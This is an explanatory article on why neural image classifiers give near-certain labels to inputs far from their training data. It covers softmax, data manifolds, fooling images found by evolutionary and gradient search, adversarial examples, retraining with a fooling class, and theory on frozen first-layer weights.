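# High-confidence regions far from the training data in neural classifiers, and what they do to synthetic data

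## What a classifier's confidence measures

A neural classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers fit to labelled examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. It returns these probabilities for any input of the right size, including television static, a letter from an unknown alphabet or a photograph of something not on the list. For many such inputs, the top probability is close to 100%. A classifier's high-confidence regions are the sets of inputs for which it gives one class a probability this high, and some of them lie very far from anything in the training data.

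These regions matter in practice because people act on the probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a car that relies more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis network that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. The regions also matter for synthetic data, because anyone with a trained classifier can search for inputs that score highly for some class, then treat the results as pictures of that class or as training data for another model. Whether either use is sound depends on what the probability measures.

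### Logits, softmax and decision regions

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

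Suppose a network sorts handwritten digits into three classes, 3, 5 and 8, and an image produces logits of 2, 1 and −1. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 10.48, gives probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The label is 3, and the confidence, meaning the largest class probability, is 70.5%. If the first logit were 6 instead of 2, the confidence would be 99.2%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many overconfident predictions to this fast growth of the exponential. Small additions to the logits change the probabilities a lot, and an even spread over the classes is uncommon.

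The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. With two classes, the softmax therefore reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference between the two logits.

A label's decision region is the set of all inputs that the classifier gives that label. The decision boundary is the surface where the top two classes tie and the label changes. Together, the regions fill the whole input space, because a standard classifier has no "none of these" output. Designers can add a class for inputs that fit none of the others, but most do not. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, observe that in a high-dimensional space, the region a classifier gives to a class may be much larger than the part occupied by that class's training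 examples.

### Almost no images are digits

MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels. This allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Letting each pixel in every MNIST image range over twenty neighbouring grey levels adds a speckle too faint to obscure the digit. All the images produced this way make up only about one in 10⁸⁶³ of the possible images, so someone who set pixels at random would see only static, however long they looked.

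A handwritten 7 can lean a little more, grow thicker or shift to the left, and at each stage it is still a 7. So each real digit has neighbours that are also digits, but only in a few of the 784 available directions. Machine-learning researchers say that the data lie near a manifold, a possibly curved sheet of low dimension inside the much larger space. A step of any size that leaves the sheet leads off-manifold.

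Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of this sheet from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. They got 7 to 13 for MNIST, depending on how many neighbours they used, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image. When they tried the method on artificial images whose generator had ten free inputs, the estimate settled at around ten, which is some reason to trust the method.

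Estimates of the sheet's dimension vary. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on images of the digit 1 alone. Six gave values between about 8 and 13, and one gave 85. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites work that rebuilt MNIST digits accurately from as few as five numbers. The sheet is also not a manifold in the strict mathematical sense, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes. Brown (2022) argues in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that image data form several separate sheets of differing dimension. Even so, on any of the plausible estimates, at least 770 of the 784 directions at a typical digit lead away from the data.

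### What training estimates and what it leaves out

Most classifiers are discriminative. They learn p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, and training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss of the form

L = −[log p(y₁|x₁) + … + log p(yₙ|xₙ)]

where each xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ its correct label. Every term belongs to a training example. A point that is not in the training set contributes nothing to the sum, so its probabilities are whatever the fitted weights happen to produce there.

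The loss also doesn't train the classifier to estimate p(x), which is how common an input is regardless of its label. The logits could in principle carry this information in their overall level, which would be high for familiar inputs and low for strange ones. But the softmax cancels that level. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an extra degree of freedom that ordinary training leaves unused.

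A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs. In a generative classifier this means p(x|y), the probability of each input within each class. Bayes' rule then gives the label probabilities, and summing over the classes gives p(x). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, stress that such a model has to account for the whole input, whereas a discriminative one can rely on any features that separate the classes. For example, in one collection of celebrity photographs very few of the blond people are men, so classifiers trained to detect blond hair typically learn to use the person's sex.

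A one-dimensional example shows how confidence can be high far from the training data. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with variance 2/3, one centred at x = −1 and the other at x = +1. Bayes' rule then gives odds of e³ˣ in favour of the right-hand class, so the ideal discriminative classifier has the single logit 3x. Its confidence is 50% at the boundary, x = 0, and 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95.3%, at x = 1, the centre of the right-hand class. At x = 4 its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹²), which is over 99.999%, although a training set of a few hundred points will very probably contain nothing that far out.

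So the classifier is most certain where it has no data. The fit is still correct, because training only teaches the classifier to tell the two classes apart, and 3x is the correct log-odds for a point that came from one of them. At x = 4 the right-hand bell curve has dropped to about a thousandth of its peak and the left-hand one to less than a hundred-millionth. Confidence depends only on the ratio of their heights, which is about 163,000 to one. A generative model would keep both heights, and would show that inputs near 4 are about 900 times rarer than inputs near 1.

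Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that linear models give more extreme predictions far from the training data than close to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, describe a similar pattern in two dimensions, where confidence grows with distance from the boundary, but concede that it need not hold for deep networks in high-dimensional spaces. There is a proof that the pattern mostly does hold for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit.

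It has been hard in practice to fix this by modeling p(x) and distrusting the label wherever p(x) is low. Grathwohl and colleagues report a test with Glow, a generative model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They compared those photographs with pictures of house numbers, which were not in Glow's training data. Glow gave the animal or vehicle photograph the higher density only about 5% of the time, while an ordinary classifier's confidence was higher on that photograph 93% of the time. Confidence therefore carries some information about familiarity, even though classifiers aren't trained to measure it.

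### Confidence and accuracy

A classifier's confidence also may not match how often it is right. A classifier is calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was on average far more confident than it was accurate, while a small older network was well calibrated. Part of their explanation is that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models instead tend to be underconfident on images like those they trained on.

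Calibration is an average over inputs from the same source as the training data, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be certain about static. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for poor calibration, does not remove the problem. It multiplies every logit by one positive number, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear rescaling that never changes a label. Halving the logit in the example above to 1.5x lowers confidence at x = 1 to 81.8%, but confidence is still 99.8% at x = 4 and above 99.999% at x = 8.

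### Activation maximisation

The usual way to find inputs that a classifier scores highly is activation maximisation, which changes an input step by step to raise a chosen output. Researchers devised it to find out what parts of a network respond to. Real photographs are ambiguous evidence for this. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*).

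1. Choose a starting image, such as random noise, a blank image or the average of the training images.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, which tells how much the score would change for a small change in each pixel.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range, for example 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 until confidence reaches a threshold, or until a set number of steps has passed.

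The calculation is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Clipping keeps the result a valid image file but doesn't make it depict anything. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that extreme pixels and fine repetitive patterns can also produce high scores, and that the basic method has no safeguard against them.

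For the one-dimensional classifier, the gradient of 3x is 3 everywhere, so with a step size of 0.1 the algorithm adds 0.3 to x at each step. Starting from x = 0, it passes the centre of the right-hand class on its fourth step and continues, because the slope is the same there. If the threshold is 99.99%, it stops after eleven steps at x = 3.3, beyond nearly every example of the class.

The choice of which score the search raises makes some difference. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw logit, because a search can also raise the softmax probability by lowering the other classes' logits. In the three-digit example, cutting the logit for 5 from 1 to −3 lifts the probability of a 3 from 70.5% to about 95%, with no more evidence of a 3. In the 2015 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues raised the softmax probability. They started from the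 average ImageNet image plus a little noise, stopped at 99.99%, and got images that were mostly unrecognisable.

### Adversarial, fooling and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is a real input that somebody has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. People can still recognize what the input shows, so one of the available labels is still correct. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel of MNIST test digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction raised the loss. Their network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although the digits were still easy to read.

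A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with near certainty, even though none of its available labels is correct. Activation maximisation can produce both fooling images and adversarial examples, depending largely on the starting point. It tends to find fooling images when it starts from random noise and adversarial examples when it starts from a real photograph.

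Ordinary images of unfamiliar things can be found without a search. For example, people can recognise a Greek letter, but a digit classifier has no class for it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an MNIST classifier with a 1.7% error rate on several kinds of such images and on plain noise. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen test digit gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen input of the other kind.

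| Input to the digit classifier | Mean confidence | Chance that a real digit scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets (Omniglot) | 86% | 96% |
| Printed letters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| Grey-scale photographs | 87% | 95% |
| Random noise, normally distributed | 91% | 90% |
| Random noise, uniformly distributed | 83% | 99% |

Although the mean confidence on noise is 91%, real digits usually score higher, so a confidence threshold catches many images that are not digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel propose this as a baseline for detecting them. Some non-digits can pass even the strictest possible threshold. Wang and colleagues mixed 31,460 Omniglot characters with MNIST digits, after removing characters that looked like digits, and accepted only images with a confidence of 1, to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Of the 5,644 images that passed, 343 were Omniglot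 characters, or about 1% of the Omniglot characters tested.

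## Unrecognisable images that networks label with near certainty

The Omniglot characters that passed the strictest confidence threshold were at least handwriting, but networks also give near-certain labels to images that show nothing recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues first demonstrated this systematically in 2015. They searched for the images that a network scored highest for each class, hoping to find recognisable pictures, but most of the results were static or abstract patterns.

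"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" tested two networks, both now obsolete. LeNet, a small digit classifier, mislabelled 0.94% of MNIST test digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, sorted images into 1,000 classes, and its top label was wrong 42.6% of the time.

### The evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps those that score best. The one used here, MAP-Elites, stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it copies a stored image at random, alters the copy and runs it through the network. If the altered image scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image. An altered copy of the strawberry image can therefore become the new bagel image. The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights or gradients.

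The search's results depend heavily on how it stores an image. Under pixel encoding, an image is a list of numbers, with one grey level per pixel for MNIST and three colour values for each of 256 × 256 pixels for ImageNet. The numbers start out random. Each initially has a 10% chance of changing at each mutation, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Pixels change independently of their neighbours, so the images stay noisy.

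Under pattern encoding, the algorithm stores each image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns its colour. Its units compute simple functions such as sines and bell curves. Passing x through a bell curve makes the left and right halves of the image mirror each other, and passing y through a sine makes a pattern repeat down the image. Because the same network colours every pixel, one mutation can alter the whole image.

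CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website PicBreeder, people bred CPPNs by picking the images they liked, and AlexNet's top label for the results was often close to the name the breeder had chosen. So if the search fails to produce recognisable objects, the encoding is not the reason.

### What the search found

On MNIST, the pixel search reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations, with images that look like static. The pattern search needed only a few generations. Its images have more strokes and bars, but they aren't digits either. Across runs, the images labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

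ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the pixel search had a median confidence of 21.59% across the classes, although it reached 99% for 45 of them. The pattern search reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median confidence of 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly.

Many of the pattern images contain fragments of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" is orange on blue, and the "remote control" is a grid of hundreds of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements, confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. They infer that the networks learn small and middle-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. Nothing in AlexNet's training penalised an image for having far more buttons than a real remote control.

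The pattern search did worst on cats and dogs, which have many closely related classes in ImageNet. One possible reason is that an image that raises the logit for one breed of spaniel tends to raise the logits for other spaniels too, and the softmax then splits the probability among them. The other is that AlexNet was trained on more images of cats and dogs than of anything else, and so overfitted them less.

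Gradient ascent, the version of activation maximisation described earlier, gave somewhat more recognisable images when the pixel values shrank slightly at every step. Average confidence fell only from 99.99% to 98.6%.

### Longer searches and newer networks

The low median for pixel noise on ImageNet was mostly due to the length of the search. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer). They also tried a much simpler method. It starts from a black image, gives one random pixel a random value in one colour channel, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. In the table, a query is one run of the network on one candidate image.

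| Search, with queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel encoding, 8,000 (original length) | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Pixel encoding, 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Pattern encoding, 2,000 (original length) | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Pattern encoding, 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| One pixel at a time, 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

These are median confidences over the 1,000 classes. The one-pixel method changed about 1% to 4% of the image, so most of each picture was still black. The medians don't reflect the classes where confidence stayed low, which brought the mean for this method on AlexNet down to 75.4%. Still, the newest of the three designs was the easiest to fool with noise.

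Other researchers have found the same thing with other methods. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) used gradient ascent from random noise to get 100% confidence from published classifiers of digits and small photographs. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) attacked CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, and showed that a single unrecognisable image could score highly for many unrelated captions.

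### Whether people can read the images

Nguyen and colleagues called the images unrecognisable without testing this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showing people 48 of the pattern images, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from the same set. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on screen, about 90% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

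That last figure makes the agreement sound stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that blindfolded participants would score about 45% on the same measure. The average participant agreed with AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. Much of the agreement came from a few images, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence.

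Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels harder to rule out. For an orange curve that AlexNet labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People's agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was exactly at chance for the pixel-encoded MNIST images. "Unrecognisable" is therefore fair for the noise and most of the patterns. People can notice a colour or curve that fits the label, but it fits many other labels just as well.

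### Whether one network's fooling images fool another

Two networks often give a fooling image the same label, which suggests that these images depend on more than the accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pattern images on one network and ran them through another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two agreed on the label for 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the MNIST images, where random guessing would give 0.1% and 10%. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images.

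The labels carried over less often between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a more accurate network of the time, and GoogLeNet gave it to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. So the images depend partly on features that different networks learn from the same photographs, and partly on quirks of the network used in the search.

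Averaging several networks did not solve the problem. After 4,000 generations, a search for images that maximised the mean confidence of three different networks had pushed that mean above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

One remedy is to add a class for fooling images and retrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues did this with pattern images, then searched for new images that would fool the retrained network.

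On MNIST, training LeNet to recognise fooling images didn't stop new ones from fooling it. Researchers added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, retrained the network, evolved images that fooled the new network, and added 1,000 of those. They repeated the process up to a fifteenth network, by which point about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence for newly evolved images fluctuated, with a low of 72.5% for the fourth network, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth. Accuracy on real digits barely changed.

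On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. That is plausible, since a digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the fooling class, which fits this explanation because those images came from CPPNs but not from this search. It had apparently learned what CPPN images look like, which is a much narrower ability than telling whether an image resembles the training data.

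The ImageNet success had other limits. Retraining prevented fooling only when there were about seven times as many fooling images as photographs in an ordinary class. On MNIST, over-representing the fooling class made no difference. The follow-up search also ran for only 5,000 generations. Given how far AlexNet's pixel-noise score rose with a longer search, some of the drop might disappear if the follow-up search ran longer.

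Gupta and colleagues got weaker results when they added a fooling class to their three networks. Confidence on new pattern images fell from 90.8% to 84.0% for AlexNet and rose for ResNet-50. The one large improvement was for ResNet-50 on pixel noise, where median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Even there, the one-pixel method still reached 99.7% when it had three times as many queries. They retrained only the last layer, which can reweigh the network's existing features but can't add new ones, so this isn't a clean test of the 2015 result.

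Goodfellow and colleagues found similarly narrow protection with plain noise. After they trained a digit network until it made no errors on noise, a single gradient step applied to the noise fooled it again.

A more recent version updates the extra class during training. In *TIE*, Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025) train a generator alongside the classifier to produce inputs for each class, and after every pass through the data they move generated images with uncertain labels into a "garbage" class. A classifier of small photographs trained this way assigned 88.2% of pictures of house numbers to the garbage class, compared with 25.1% when the garbage class stayed fixed. The generated images also looked more like their classes as training went on. But the test inputs were ordinary images from other collections, and the study did not include a new search for fooling images. The procedure also never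 moves an unrecognisable image into the garbage class if the classifier labels it with near certainty, because it moves only images with uncertain labels.

### The hypothesis that classes get too much space

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that a class's region may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image deep inside the region, far from any boundary, could then get high confidence even if it barely resembles the examples. Their sketch of this idea shows the fooling images far from both the data and the boundary.

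The experiment shows that most classes have high-confidence images that don't resemble the data, and that a crude search can find them. Different runs found varied patterns for the same class, which suggests that there are many separate ways to reach high confidence. But the experiment doesn't show that the regions are large, because a search that climbs towards higher confidence can find regions too small to hit by chance. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure the regions' volume or any image's distance from a boundary.

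Random noise is better evidence of how large these regions are than images found by a search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of normally distributed noise to a digit network. It gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them, and its average confidence on those samples was 92.8%. About half the values in such a sample are negative, which real pixel values never are. They called the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet, and attributed the geometric look of the pattern images to the encoding.

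The noise results also complicate the hypothesis, because the false positives were spread very unevenly across classes. The digit network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, about half the false positives were frogs and none were airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. Yet one gradient step from random noise produced an "airplane", the hardest class, about a quarter of the time, so a class can be easy to reach even if the network rarely assigns random noise to it.

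Nguyen and colleagues suggested fixing this by also modelling p(x), but that approach failed with Glow on house numbers. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found the same failure in three families of generative model.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate generative model for each digit and found that this alone was not enough, because the softmax still depends only on the ratios between likelihoods. If an image has a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ under one class and 10⁻⁹ under the only other, the softmax gives 99.9% confidence in the first, even though both likelihoods are tiny. They therefore added a small constant to every class's score. With a constant of 0.001, confidence in this example falls to 50%. The same change did not help ordinary networks. Generative classifiers have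 also been hard to extend beyond digits. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained robust ones for MNIST, but the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10.

### Confidently classified counterfeits

Evolution and gradient ascent require a separate search for each image. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, instead train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. Once trained, the generator can produce any number of images without a new search.

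The generator receives random numbers and a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the requested class and 0 for the others. Its image goes through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the generator to reduce the loss

L = α·L_KL + β·L_CE + γ·L_cosine + δ·L_ortho

The cross-entropy term L_CE is −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the requested class. L_KL measures how far the classifier's full set of probabilities is from the one-hot vector. With a one-hot target it also equals −log p, so both terms reward confidence in the requested class. The other two terms penalise similar features among images in a batch, which keeps the generator from making the same picture every time. An earlier version, in *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024), used random probability vectors instead of one-hot ones, so it could target less than full confidence.

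Suhail and Sethi tried this on small convolutional classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other collections of small images, and the classifiers labelled the counterfeits with near-perfect confidence. They describe the counterfeits as far from the training data, but their evidence is a display of sample images with confidence scores. Although the images look unlike the training data, the loss has no term that pushes them away from it, and Suhail and Sethi did not measure any distance, even to the nearest training example.

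The method in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from a real image that the network labels correctly and changes the pixels while keeping the loss for that label low. Whenever the result comes within a set distance of the original, the method pushes it back out. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave the original label with about 100% confidence at distances up to 16, which is equivalent to changing every colour value by 29% of its full range.

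A second, separately trained network still labelled 48.5% of these images correctly, compared with about 15% when the same amount of random noise was added to images instead. So the altered images keep some traces of their class that noise would have destroyed. How often another network kept the label varied by dataset, from about 97% of the time on MNIST to 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet photographs.

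Even a distance of 16 from the starting photograph doesn't show that an image is far from all natural images, since another ordinary photograph could be just as far from the starting one. A detector that compares an image's internal features with those of the training data gives better evidence. It flagged every altered image, while detectors based on confidence flagged none. Borji could also adapt the method to evade the feature detector without changing the network's label.

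## Why training leaves a network's behaviour off the data unconstrained

The hypothesis that classes get too much space concerns images far from the data. But a network can also make mistakes very close to a real image, after a small step in a direction in which the training images never vary. For simple networks, part of the cause is that training never changes the weights that respond to those directions, which follows from the formula for the gradient.

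### Weights that keep their random starting values

In a fully connected first layer, each unit i computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, wᵢ·x, where wᵢ is the unit's list of weights. At every step, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the loss's gradient from wᵢ. By the chain rule, that gradient is

∂L/∂wᵢ = cᵢ₁x₁ + … + cᵢₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. Each cᵢⱼ is a single number, the rate at which the loss changes as the unit's weighted sum on example j rises.

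Every update is therefore a sum of multiples of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, such as a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space, then every update lies in it too. The component of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace thus keeps its random initial value. The later layers affect only the numbers cᵢⱼ, so this holds for a network of any depth.

In MNIST, some corner pixels are black, with a value of 0, in every training digit. The gradient for a weight on one of these pixels is multiplied by the pixel's value, so it is always 0 and the weight stays at its random initial value. The weight has no effect on the network's output for any training digit, but it can change the output for an image in which that pixel is lighter.

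Suppose a unit has two inputs, and the second is 0 in all the training data. The unit's weights start at 0.3 and −0.5, and training raises the first to 2. The second stays at −0.5 because its input is always 0, and more training examples of the same kind would not change it. The weighted sum is 2 on the training input (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 4), so a ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, outputs 2 on the training input and 0 at (1, 4).

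The result is exact only for plain gradient descent, including the usual version that uses a few examples at a time. Adam, a popular variant, rescales each weight's update separately, so the update can leave the subspace. Convolutional networks are a bigger exception. Their first-layer units take small patches of the image as input, so the gradient is a sum of multiples of patches. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 numbers, and patches from photographs vary in all 27 directions, so no direction is frozen.

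### How small a step flips the label

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyses how the frozen weights affect a trained network. The network has d inputs and m hidden ReLU units, and the sign of its output N(x) determines which of two labels it assigns. The first-layer weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. Each output weight is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the first layer. The data lie in a subspace with ℓ directions perpendicular to it. The theorems make no other assumptions about the number or arrangement of examples.

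The first theorem shows that, at any point in the subspace where k units are active, the gradient of the output in the directions perpendicular to the subspace almost certainly has a length of at least √(kℓ/2md). For 784 inputs, data in a 32-dimensional subspace and half the units active, that is 0.49. If the slope stayed the same, a step of length about 2 would cancel an output of 1. That step is short compared with an image whose pixel values are all around 1, which has a length of about 28.

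The slope does change along the way, because units switch on and off. The second theorem gets around this by constructing a particular direction. For a point with a positive output, it adds up the frozen parts of the weights of all units with negative output weights, then subtracts those of the units with positive ones. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a step in this direction raises the input to every negative unit and lowers the input to every positive one. The output falls until its sign flips, after a step no longer than

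8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label. The direction is the same for every point with that label, and its reverse works for the other label. Only the size of the step varies.

For very large inputs, the step is small compared with the length of a typical image, which grows like √d, while the output at the points closest to the boundary grows no faster than the square of log d. At the size of MNIST the guarantee is weak. If a quarter of the units count towards k′, the bound is about 46 times the output, which for an output of 1 is longer than the image. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units with 784 inputs. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the slope result does not need it.

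Even before training, a small change to the input can flip the sign of a network's output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves this for networks with random weights. With high probability, the output at a given input is at most some constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving against the gradient for that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to make a positive output negative. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, training does not reduce this sensitivity in the perpendicular directions.

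### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Melamed and colleagues prove that starting with smaller weights reduces the problem, as expected if leftover weights cause it. Cutting the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the slope perpendicular to the data to 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 784 inputs.

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, works more gradually. It adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, which multiplies the frozen part by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the frozen part takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

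Smaller starting weights also helped in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights made the network harder to fool with changes perpendicular to those dimensions and with unrestricted changes. It had almost no effect on how easily changes within the 32 dimensions fooled the network, as the theory predicts.

*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result when every layer is trained. Its networks have no ReLUs and reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements instead of classifying them. Weight decay almost eliminates the networks' response to directions outside the data after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Without weight decay, noise in those directions keeps distorting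 the reconstruction. Stronger decay suppresses the response in fewer steps but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) doubt that leftover weights are the main cause. Even after a network labels every training example correctly, it can lower its loss by enlarging the trained part of its weights. The leftover part stays the same size, so its share of the total would shrink towards zero with unlimited training. Real training stops long before that, and they accept that starting weights still matter in practice. But smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly in their simulations.

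Their simulated data differ from the exact subspace because each cluster of examples has its own small random offset in the directions outside the main signal. The network learns from these offsets because they help identify the cluster, and an attacker can then reverse them. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the change needed in each input shrinks towards zero.

### Many tiny changes that add up

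Goodfellow and colleagues gave an older argument that does not depend on leftover weights or a subspace. If a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude a, then raising each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by ε increases the logit by εan, because every change pushes it up.

For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and weights averaging 0.05 in size, changing each pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by 9.8. In a two-class classifier, a shift that large can turn 99% confidence in the right label into more than 99% confidence in the wrong one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.05, randomly increasing or decreasing each pixel by 0.25 typically moves the logit by only about 0.35, which is 28 times less.

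A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after this change. Larger images need much smaller changes. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers, so with an average weight of 0.01, changing each number by 0.007 moves the logit by 10.5. A change of 0.007 is about the smallest an ordinary image file can store, and it was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

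The cancelling is also why training on noisy images gives so little protection. A digit network trained with random changes of 0.25 per pixel mislabelled 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on adversarial digits reduced this to 17.9%.

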